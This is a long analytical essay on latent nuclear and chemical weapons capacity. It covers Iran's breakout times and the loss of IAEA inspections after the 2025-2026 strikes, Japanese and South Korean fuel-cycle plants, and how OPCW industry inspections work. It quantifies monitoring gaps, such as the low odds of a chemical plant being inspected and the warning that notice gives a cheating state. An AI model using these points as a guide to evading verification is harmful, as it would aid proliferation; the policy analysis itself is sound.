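President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in May 2019, step by step and usually after telling the IAEA. Because the breaches were open and easy to reverse, the Arms Control Association saw them as evidence that Iran wanted sanctions relief more than a bomb. In 2021 Iran raised its enrichment to 20% and then to 60%, a level it had no obvious civilian need for.

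The published estimates of breakout time, from the Arms Control Association's 2020 and 2025 briefs, fell accordingly:

| Date | Declared machines and stock | Time to one bomb's worth of material |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013, before the interim deal | More than 10,000 IR-1s; about 200 kg of gas at 20%, plus low-enriched gas | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to early 2019, under the 2015 deal | 5,060 IR-1s; up to 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | About 12 months |
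| June 2020 | More than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines; 1,088 kg at 2% to 4.5% | 3 to 6 months |
| Early June 2025 | 126 cascades; more than 400 kg at 60% | Days, with material for up to ten bombs within weeks |

Iran's enrichment programme in 2025 shows how stored work accumulates. The main hall at Natanz, which held 102 of the country's 126 cascades, did most of the work by enriching uranium to about 5%. Fordow, a small, well-protected plant inside a mountain, finished the work with only 16 cascades. In the last quarter before the war, Fordow produced 166 kg of uranium at 60% and the pilot plant at Natanz produced 19 kg, together more than four significant quantities.

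Monitoring also deteriorated. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. From then on the IAEA could count centrifuges only once Iran had installed them. Iran could make centrifuges faster than it was installing them, so it may have stored some. In November 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency did not know where all the centrifuges were.

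In the spring of 2025, the main remaining safeguard on Iran's uranium was frequent inspection of Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. But Iran could have made a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in days, so a monthly visit might have discovered it only after Iran had moved it. More frequent visits could have caught the attempt sooner, but governments would then have had only days to respond, and in practice they could have done little except bomb.

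Iran did not use the opportunity. It had been at this threshold for more than a year, and US intelligence agencies repeated in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon. This supports Crisis Group's point that a short breakout time does not make a government want a bomb. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because other governments had to rely on Iran not changing its mind.

### The strikes

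On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had arranged to visit it on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, dropping its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and also striking Natanz and Isfahan.

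The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from earlier operating records, but nobody outside Iran has checked any of it since.

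In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a new resolution demanding information about the uranium. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium at 20% and 60%, and asked to go in, but Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped altogether for a time.

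Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power reactor in June 2026. In the preceding months they had no access to any other declared site, including ten that the June 2025 bombing had left untouched, so physical damage cannot fully explain the lack of access. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president publicly threatens its nuclear sites. It also wants assurances that information it gives the agency will stay confidential.

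Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency stated that it did not know the Isfahan enrichment plant's "exact location" or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors might have known its layout years before the bombing.

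The agency's board has pressed Iran with little effect. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, but the Arms Control Association judged that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had opposed the referral and can veto any measure (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Baruch had worried about the veto in 1946. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again urged Iran to let inspectors in. They complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

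### What bombing removed and what it cost

American estimates of how long the damage in 2025 set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to years. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated "a few months". The Pentagon later said one to two years, and the director of national intelligence said Iran would need years to rebuild its three main sites. These estimates partly measure different things. Iran does not have to rebuild Natanz to make one bomb, so restoring the industry can take years while making a weapon takes much less time.

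Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports estimates of how long Iran would need to produce the uranium and build a bomb, citing sources familiar with US intelligence. Before June 2025, analysts estimated about three to six months. After June 2025, they estimated nine months to a year, and in May 2026, after two more months of war, the estimate was unchanged. Producing the uranium alone would have taken only days before June 2025, so nearly all of the original three to six months was time to build the weapon.

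The June 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. It also wrecked a facility at Isfahan that could have turned uranium into the metal a bomb needs. Iran has made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory, though, and could probably rebuild the equipment fairly quickly. The bombing did not remove most of the enrichment work already stored in Iran's uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's 2025 brief, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress that the storage tunnels at Isfahan were too deep for even the largest American bombs, so the United States struck the entrances. The International Atomic Energy Agency believes that about half the 60% uranium was in those tunnels. Iran may have moved some of the rest, which it keeps in small canisters. It had told the agency in June 2025 that it was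 taking "special measures" to protect its material.

The same SWU arithmetic suggests how much the loss of the machines matters. Suppose Iran saved 200 IR-2m centrifuges and installed them at a hidden site, where they could do about 1,000 SWU a year. Starting from 60% uranium, the site would need about three weeks to produce enough for one bomb and most of a year for ten. It would then have to use the stock enriched to up to 5%, which would take more than a year per bomb, and after that natural uranium, which would take more than five years per bomb. Nobody outside Iran knows whether such a site exists. The Arms Control Association treats one as the worst case and also estimates that its breakout time would be weeks.

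Bombing therefore did more to limit how many weapons Iran could make than to delay the first one. It delayed an arsenal of fifty by years but a single bomb by perhaps half a year, mostly in the stages after enrichment. It also left other governments without their best means of detecting that Iran had started to make one.

That loss is hard to make up. The American estimate of nine months to a year starts from a decision to build a bomb, and by November 2026 seventeen months had passed since the first strikes. If Iran had decided in the summer of 2025, that time would already have run out. Analysts evidently believe it did not, but they now have to rely on spies, intercepted communications and satellites to find out. Israel's attacks suggest that its intelligence on Iran is excellent, but other countries have managed to hide enrichment. Heinonen's examples include a Soviet centrifuge programme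 that went undetected for years and a North Korean plant that came as a surprise.

The attacks are only partly responsible for the lost knowledge. Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors four years earlier, and the agency maintains that no attack entitles a state to suspend its safeguards obligations. Still, inspectors had regular access to the enriched uranium at Natanz and Fordow until 13 June, and none afterwards. The timing of the Isfahan declaration also sets a bad precedent. Monitoring capacity depends on governments reporting where their plants are, and Iran reported one the day before the attack. Other states may conclude that a declaration helps an attacker choose targets, whether or not Israel used that one.

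Defenders of the strikes can reply that the old arrangement no longer left time to respond to a breakout. Inspectors could have reported one in 2025, but no government could have organised sanctions in a few days, and destroying the plants after the uranium had left them would have achieved little. This is a fair criticism of the situation in June 2025, but a weaker argument against the 2015 limits, under which inspectors could have given about a year's notice.

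A new agreement would need a starting inventory of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and there is no longer one. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if none of the uranium-235 is wasted, and that is less than a tenth of the last known stock. Even with full access, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a missing 42 kg was under rubble or in a warehouse. The missing centrifuges pose the same problem.

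The two governments also disagree about the order of the steps, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946. *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (Higashi, 2026), an opinion article from 1 December citing diplomats, reports that the United States demands a single comprehensive deal that would include inspections and the disposal of the highly enriched uranium. Iran wants to proceed in stages, as in a memorandum the two sides signed in June. On 11 November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, ruled out letting any enriched material leave the country (Reuters, *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country*, 2026).

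Diluting the uranium inside Iran would partly substitute for shipping it abroad. Blending all 440.9 kg with natural uranium to reach 3.67% would produce nearly nine tonnes, more than forty times what the 2015 deal allowed. With 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges running again, Iran would be about three months from having enough material for a bomb, instead of a few days. To be a year away again, it would still have to ship most of the diluted uranium abroad or dilute it much further.

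## Japan and the case for tolerating latent capacity

Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that has both an industrial enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium. The plant and the plutonium are legal and under inspection. Measured by breakout time, Japan is far closer to a bomb than Iran was under the 2015 deal, yet no government treats its plants as an emergency.

### What Japan holds

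Japan's two main fuel plants are both at Rokkasho, a village in Aomori prefecture in the north. *六ヶ所再処理工場* (Asaishi, 2026), a set of slides by a campaigner who leads a lawsuit against the plants, gives the centrifuge plant's nominal capacity as 450 tonnes of separative work (450,000 SWU) a year, down from 1,500. That is about ninety times the capacity of Iran's permitted centrifuges, and enough to enrich natural uranium for a first bomb in about four days. The plant probably runs well below that figure, because its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, is still installing upgraded centrifuges, but even at a tenth of the capacity it could produce enough for a bomb in six weeks.

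The plutonium needs no enrichment. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which Japan's utilities want to reuse in mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. British and French plants did most of this work under contract, and much of the separated plutonium is still in those countries. The latest official figures, for the end of 2025, come from the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The last column divides them by 8 kg, the significant quantity.

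| Location | Separated plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plants in Japan | 3,907 | 490 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 2,224 | 280 |
| **All sites in Japan** | **9,911** | **1,240** |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **44,392** | **5,550** |

The IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to the plutonium in Japan as to weapons-grade plutonium, because a state could build a bomb with either. Defenders of the programme argue that the plutonium in Japan makes poor weapons, since only about two thirds of it consists of the isotopes that fission most readily. Most of it is mixed with uranium, which adds a chemical step, but the IAEA estimates that converting fresh mixtures of this kind for use in a bomb would take only one to three weeks.

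Rokkasho's reprocessing plant would add to the stock if it ever opened. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that construction began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997, and that the company has since postponed the date 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, which Aomori's governor says the company will definitely miss. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026) shows that in September 2026 the regulator was still telling the company to keep working towards an amended design application. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises the company's schedule, under which the plant would recover 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal year 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by 2030. Its maximum output would be about twice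 that, enough for some 800 bombs a year.

### Inspection and the promise of no surplus

Japan accepts the IAEA's ordinary safeguards and the Additional Protocol. In June 2026 the agency concluded that all nuclear material in the country had remained in peaceful use during 2025. It found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Inspectors examined the design of the Rokkasho plant during construction, and they have their own instruments and a laboratory on site.

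Inspectors need more than accounting because a large reprocessing plant handles too much material to measure exactly. If the measurements at Rokkasho were accurate to 1%, the uncertainty at full output would be about 64 kg a year, or eight significant quantities. In 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged that the older plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than they had calculated it should, and they attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay. Cameras, seals and the continuous presence of inspectors make it hard to remove material unseen, even when accounting can't rule out that some was removed.

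Japan also promises not to hold plutonium "without specific purposes". Its Atomic Energy Commission said in 2018 that Japan would reduce the stock, and every year the utilities publish their plans for using it. The total has fallen only slightly since, from the 45.7 tonnes that The Japan Times (2019) reported for the end of 2018 to 44.4 tonnes. The utilities used no plutonium in 2025, although *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2023) reports that in 2022 they planned to use about 6.6 tonnes a year by 2030.

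The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について* projects that the stock will grow again once Rokkasho starts, from 43.6 tonnes in fiscal year 2027 to 45.0 in 2028. It lists four reactors able to burn MOX fuel, which together would use about 2.1 tonnes a year. If Rokkasho recovered 3.2 tonnes a year, the stock would grow by about 140 bombs' worth annually unless more reactors joined or the government limited the plant's output. The policy allows the government to do so but sets no binding number, and it counts a plan to burn the plutonium someday as a purpose.

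Japan has a civilian reason to continue reprocessing. It is running out of room for used fuel, as the Associated Press' *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026) describes, and a reprocessing plant gives reactor operators somewhere to send it.

### Why Japan alarms others less than Iran

Other governments tolerate Japan's plants because they don't expect Japan to try to build a bomb. Warning time cannot explain the difference in treatment. Even if inspectors noticed within days that Japan had seized its own plutonium, other governments would have a few weeks at most before Japan could have bomb components.

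Governments that tolerate Japan's latent capacity have several grounds for doing so. Since the late 1960s, Japan's parliament and successive governments have endorsed the principles of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. Japan publishes its plutonium holdings to the kilogram, in more detail than international guidelines require, and has never shut inspectors out as Iran did in 2021. It also depends on an American promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and would put that promise at risk by building its own. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States consented in advance to Japan's reprocessing of American-supplied fuel, and it can suspend that consent. Iran, by contrast, had concealed enrichment plants, had no such ally and had enriched uranium to 60%.

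Critics reply that a government's intentions change faster than its nuclear plants. In 1969 a Japanese Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that the country keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons, whatever it decided about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued in 2011 for keeping commercial reactors partly because they would let Japan produce a warhead quickly. Japan's openness also has limits. Matsukubo complains in *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory* that the published figures no longer separate the company's holdings from those of the state research agency.

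Iran is the critics' best example. In the mid-1970s it was an American ally, and the Ford administration was prepared to sell it reactors and to consider reprocessing there. The 1979 revolution replaced the Shah's government within months. If the planned plants had been running by then, the new government would have inherited them.

This is a strong objection to relying on trust alone, but a change of that kind is hard to hide. Japan could hardly move towards a bomb without a public argument, a crisis in the alliance and probably a dispute with the inspectors, all of which might take years. Governments that tolerate its plants rely on these political signs for warning, because monitoring the plants no longer provides enough. That is reasonable for an open society with a free press, but much less so for a state where a few people could decide in private.

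### South Korea asks for the same

Japan's position also sets a standard that its neighbours can demand. In October 2025 Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump agreed that the United States would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and would back nuclear-powered submarines. Formal negotiations opened on 2 June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). By September officials were still discussing changes to the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, which requires American consent for enrichment and reprocessing (Yonhap, *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation*, 2026).

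South Korea already runs a large reactor fleet on imported enriched uranium, so it has a better commercial case for enrichment than many countries. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) adds a fairness argument, since Washington had just shown it was willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium.

South Korea's record is weaker than Japan's. It ran a secret weapons programme in the 1970s until American pressure ended it. In 2004 it admitted to undeclared laboratory experiments with plutonium and enriched uranium, and the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not formally find a violation. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington’s Nuclear Rules*, accepts that the old restrictions answered real risks but argues that the country and the fuel market have changed since.

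South Korea's intent is also harder to read. Polls regularly find that a large majority of South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons, and the former American official Eliot Kang has warned that such talk could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). In 1992 the two Koreas agreed that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea built both, while South Korea has kept to the agreement even though it no longer protects the country. Permission to enrich would shorten South Korea's breakout time and could give other governments reason to ask for the same.

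### Deterrence without weapons

Some writers have seen latent capacity as a way to get rid of nuclear weapons. Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, accepted that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build them. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that the nuclear powers destroy their arsenals but keep an agreed readiness to rebuild them. A government that cheated would know that its rivals could soon do the same, so "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". He also called for limits on conventional forces, and for defences strong enough to stop a small attack, so that a government that secretly kept or built a handful of bombs would gain little.

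Michael Mazarr's proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals", published in the journal *Survival* in 1995, would go less far than Schell's, which would replace weapons with the capacity to produce them. Under Mazarr's proposal, states would keep a stockpile but take their warheads apart and store the components away from the missiles under monitoring. Nobody would have a weapon ready to fire, but owners could reassemble some within days or weeks.

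Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than today's. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he predicted that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild, along with plans to strike one another's nuclear plants. In any crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding, and whoever finished first could threaten the rest or destroy their plants.

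The size of that advantage depends on how quickly the rival detects the cheating. If both countries have the same breakout time and the rival starts as soon as it notices, the cheat's lead equals the time the rival took to notice. For example, if each needs eight weeks to make a first bomb and the rival notices after three, the cheat has a bomb three weeks earlier. If the rival notices after one week, the lead is one week.

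Schell answered that a short lead is worth little if the victim can still rebuild, which requires each side to have enough well-protected sites for some to survive a first strike. Schelling had made a related point in a 1962 article on deterrence under total disarmament, where stability depended on whether a head start in rearming would be decisive. The consultants of 1946 had a similar reason for wanting to spread the international authority's plants among countries. Defenders of disarmament can also point out that a race to rearm lasting weeks leaves more time for diplomacy than missiles that arrive in half an hour.

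Schelling's objection still seems stronger on survival. A submarine at sea is hard to find, but an enrichment plant stays in one place, and inspectors must know where it is for anyone to trust the agreement. The declarations that keep detection time short therefore also give an attacker a list of targets. Governments could hide or bury reserve sites, but each hidden site would weaken the assurance that nobody was cheating. A version of Schell's scheme might work between states that no longer expected to fight each other, but those states would need it least.

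### What the statistics show

Political scientists have tested whether latent capacity deters anyone today. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a dataset of known enrichment and reprocessing plants in more than thirty countries from 1939 to 2012. In a first test, countries with such plants were less likely to be targeted in militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. But Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) that latent capacity brought few of the benefits associated with actual weapons and could bring disadvantages.

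Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024) argues that latent capacity can both deter and provoke. It can deter because an attack might push the victim into building a bomb, because the victim might have one before a long war ended, or because the attacker cannot be sure that the victim doesn't already have one. It can also provoke arms races and preventive attacks, especially when others believe that the state is heading for a weapon. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), which relies on case studies, finds that a state is best placed to win concessions when it has a moderate level of nuclear technology. With too little, its threat to build a bomb is not believable, and with too much, it struggles to convince others that it will stop if they make concessions.

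*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which governments attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to do either when they had recently fought the other state, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Iran fitted that description for Israel in 2025, but Japan does not fit it for the United States.

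The evidence is thin. There are few latent states, and they do not acquire their plants at random. A government may build them because it already feels threatened, which would make latent capacity look more dangerous than it is, or because it is rich and well allied, which would make it look safer. A measure that counts any plant also treats a laboratory the same as an industrial complex. If an enemy bombs a country before it finishes its first plant, that country may never be counted as latent, so the data can leave out some of the attacks that latency provokes. The data also end before Israel and the United States attacked Iran.

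## Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

More than thirty countries have had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Eighty countries have chemical plants that international inspectors may visit, because a plant that makes pesticides or drugs has much of what is needed to make a chemical weapon. The inspectors' authority comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023. The stockpiles totalled 70,494 tonnes (OPCW, 2025).

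The chemical industry handles far more material than those stockpiles ever held. In 2023 countries reported trading about 569,000 tonnes of the chemicals on one of the treaty's three lists, about eight times the weight of all the chemical weapons the OPCW had watched its members destroy. No government would close this industry, so the treaty has to leave the capacity in place and check how its owners use it.

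### Why a list was not enough

If the negotiators had simply banned a list of known poisons, the treaty would have outlawed chemicals with ordinary uses and missed poisons invented later. Factories now use huge quantities of chlorine and phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics and other products. The nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was a Novichok, a type not yet on the treaty's lists.

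The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them are chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

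In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. Epibatidine comes from a South American frog, though laboratories can also make it, and it is not on any of the treaty's lists. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, who then led the organisation, explained that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed.

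The rule's weakness is that inspectors cannot see a purpose. Acheson's consultants had the same worry in 1946 about national uranium plants. The wording about types and quantities helps somewhat, because a waterworks has a reason to hold chlorine, but not in cylinders fitted for dropping from a helicopter. For the most dangerous chemicals, the treaty also has something like the consultants' "red light". A country may make more than laboratory amounts of them only at sites it has declared, so making more than that at an undeclared site is a violation whatever the owner intends.

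### The three schedules and the residual class

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals listed. The table combines the rules in the UK government's guide for manufacturers, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, with the OPCW's counts for 2024.

| Class | Inspection threshold per year | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Inspectable sites | Inspected in 2024 |
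|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents with little or no civilian use | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: past weapons and precursors that industry uses in bulk | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 374 | 10 |
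| Other chemical production facilities | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

Schedule 1 contains the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, and chlorine is not in any schedule.

The last row of the table, the residual class, contains seven in eight of the inspectable sites. These plants make "discrete organic chemicals", which covers almost any single compound of carbon. They make no scheduled chemicals, but they are in the system because their equipment could make them. A government must declare such a plant if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many warfare agents.

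Governments declare less information when the perceived danger is lower. For Schedule 1, they report production, acquisition, consumption, storage and trade. For Schedule 3, they report only production and trade. For the residual class, they report that the plant exists, what broad groups of products it makes and roughly how much. They do not describe its processes, so inspectors often arrive knowing very little about it.

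Many countries' declarations arrive late or conflict with those of their trading partners. Of the 90 countries that declared activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait's declaration arrived a year late. The OPCW also compares exporters' and importers' declarations, and found discrepancies in 567 of 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023. Most probably have innocent explanations, such as two customs offices counting differently, but with discrepancies in 70% of these transfers, a real diversion would be hard to distinguish from a clerical error.

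### One inspection from notice to report

The UK government's guide describes what happens when the OPCW selects a British factory for inspection, such as one that makes 500 tonnes a year of an unlisted solvent.

At least five days before the visit, the OPCW notifies the British authorities, who telephone the company. Two to four inspectors fly to one of six designated airports. British officials check their United Nations passports, their written instructions and their equipment, which must be on an approved list. The inspectors must reach the factory within twelve hours of landing.

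The company begins with a briefing on the site and its products, which may take three hours but usually takes one. The inspectors can then tour the site and agree on a plan. Their main tasks are to check the declaration and to look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, especially any sign that the factory makes them. They may ask to see production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings. They may also visit the medical room and the fire station, where the supplies could suggest that staff handle something more toxic than a solvent. They do not operate the site's equipment.

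Under "managed access", the company can protect its trade secrets by covering machines, logging off computers or letting inspectors choose a few files at random from a cabinet, but it must still show that it complies with the treaty.

The inspectors then check the company's records. At a site that handles scheduled chemicals, they try to balance what came in against what the plant used, sold and threw away, over one to three years or more. At this factory they check only the previous year's total. Company staff can take samples for the inspectors to analyse, but inspectors used sampling at only six of the 200 industrial sites they visited in 2024.

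The visit ends within 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The team then has another day to write up its preliminary findings and discuss them with the company and the officials. A final report usually follows within two weeks. In it, the inspectors may request small corrections to the declaration or record an "issue requiring further attention", such as a plant that the company should have declared. The worst result is an "uncertainty", which means the inspectors could not rule out a violation because they lacked records or access. In 2024 inspectors asked for fuller information after 108 visits and recorded eleven issues and no uncertainties. Because of errors in declarations, three of the 137 visits in the residual class were to plants that did not qualify for inspection.

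This procedure is good at finding mistakes, but a government that was cheating would have five days' warning, long enough to stop a process and move the product. Traces would be harder to remove, though inspectors could miss them if they took no samples.

### The chance of a visit

A computer program chooses which sites to inspect, based on the apparent risk in each plant's declaration and how recently inspectors last came. In Britain, inspectors visit a Schedule 1 site every two or three years and a Schedule 2 site every three or four. The British guide gives no typical interval for Schedule 3 sites or the residual class because the choice depends on too many factors.

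The average can be worked out from the OPCW's own figures. In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of 4,441 plants in the residual class:

137 ÷ 4,441 ≈ 3.1% a year

At that rate, a plant would wait 32 years on average for an inspection. If selection were purely random, 73% of plants would go ten years without one (0.969 to the tenth power). The real share is probably somewhat lower, since the program favours plants that inspectors have not seen.

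A plant's chance of inspection also depends on its country. An annex to the treaty limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and residual plants combined. The limit is three plus 5% of the number of such plants, or twenty, whichever is lower. A country with 40 plants can receive five inspections, or one for every eight plants, while a country with 1,000 can receive twenty, or one for every fifty. The rule spreads the burden among members, but it makes a violator least likely to be inspected in a country with a large chemical industry. Britain had 69 declarations in the residual class in 2024 and received six inspections, about as many as the rule allows. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), it received three in 2025, when it had 66 declarations.

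The OPCW's documents confirm that industry inspections have fallen. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but the pandemic cut that to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023, and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, 130 of the inspections were at plants in the residual class, so a plant in that class had about a 2.9% chance of being inspected that year if the number of plants stayed the same.

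In March 2026 Arias said the OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It had already done 45 by then, but he warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. The 2027 figure may have changed, because the catalogue of the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an October 2026 decision by the OPCW's Executive Council on the draft 2027 budget. Britain supported a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

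Returning to 241 inspections a year would change little. If the residual class kept its share, it would receive about 160 visits a year, and each plant's annual chance of a visit would rise to 3.6%. At 137 visits a year, if a government took over one declared plant for three months to make nerve agent, the chance that inspectors would arrive in that time is less than 1%. If it used ten plants at once, the chance of a visit to at least one would be about 7%. In the inequality used for nuclear breakout, the detection time for any one plant would be decades.

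Routine inspections also oblige eighty governments to keep a register of their chemical plants and to have laws that make companies answer questions, and they give honest countries a way to show that they are complying. The British guide reasonably describes the system as a "confidence-building measure". It is a weak way to catch a determined government, much weaker than the IAEA's monthly checks on bomb-grade uranium.

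### Destroying and converting weapons plants

The treaty is stricter with plants that have already made weapons. It defines a chemical weapons production facility as any equipment designed, built or used to make chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, along with the building that houses it. Fourteen countries declared 97 such facilities. By the end of 2023 the OPCW had certified that these countries had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that 13 countries destroyed facilities and 5 converted them, so some did both.

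Members normally had to destroy their chemical weapons plants, but a government could convert one to civilian use if it persuaded the other members that it needed the plant. It still had to destroy the specialised equipment. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other civilian plant that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Under the treaty, Libya converted its weapons plant at Rabta into a pharmaceutical factory, which it had claimed the plant was in the 1980s.

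Inspectors return to a converted plant for ten years, after which the OPCW decides what further checks the plant needs. In Britain they made 30 visits to former weapons plants between 1997 and 2014 and then stopped. Inspections have continued elsewhere, with visits to two converted plants in Libya in 2024 and, more recently, to one in Russia and one in Iraq.

This is the treaty's clearest success against production capacity. But its rule for converted plants compares them with ordinary plants of the time, which have become more adaptable since negotiators wrote the rule.

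### Plants that can make many things

A refinery or fertiliser works makes much the same product for decades, and an inspector can identify the type of plant from its layout. Many drug and pesticide makers instead use multipurpose plants, where they make one product for a few weeks, clean the equipment and start another. Corrosion-resistant vessels and elaborate ventilation were once grounds for suspicion, but companies now need similar precautions to protect workers from very potent medicines. In 2024, OPCW members discussed how to treat plants that make these medicines.

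Small continuous reactors make the type of plant an even weaker sign of weapons production. They pass a steady stream of chemicals through narrow channels instead of mixing a large batch in a tank, and a company can raise output by running them longer or adding more reactors. They can fit in a room, so satellite images would show nothing unusual. The treaty's tonnage thresholds were meant for larger plants. A plant making 29 tonnes a year of unlisted phosphorus compounds need not be declared, yet the treaty allows an entire country only one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals.

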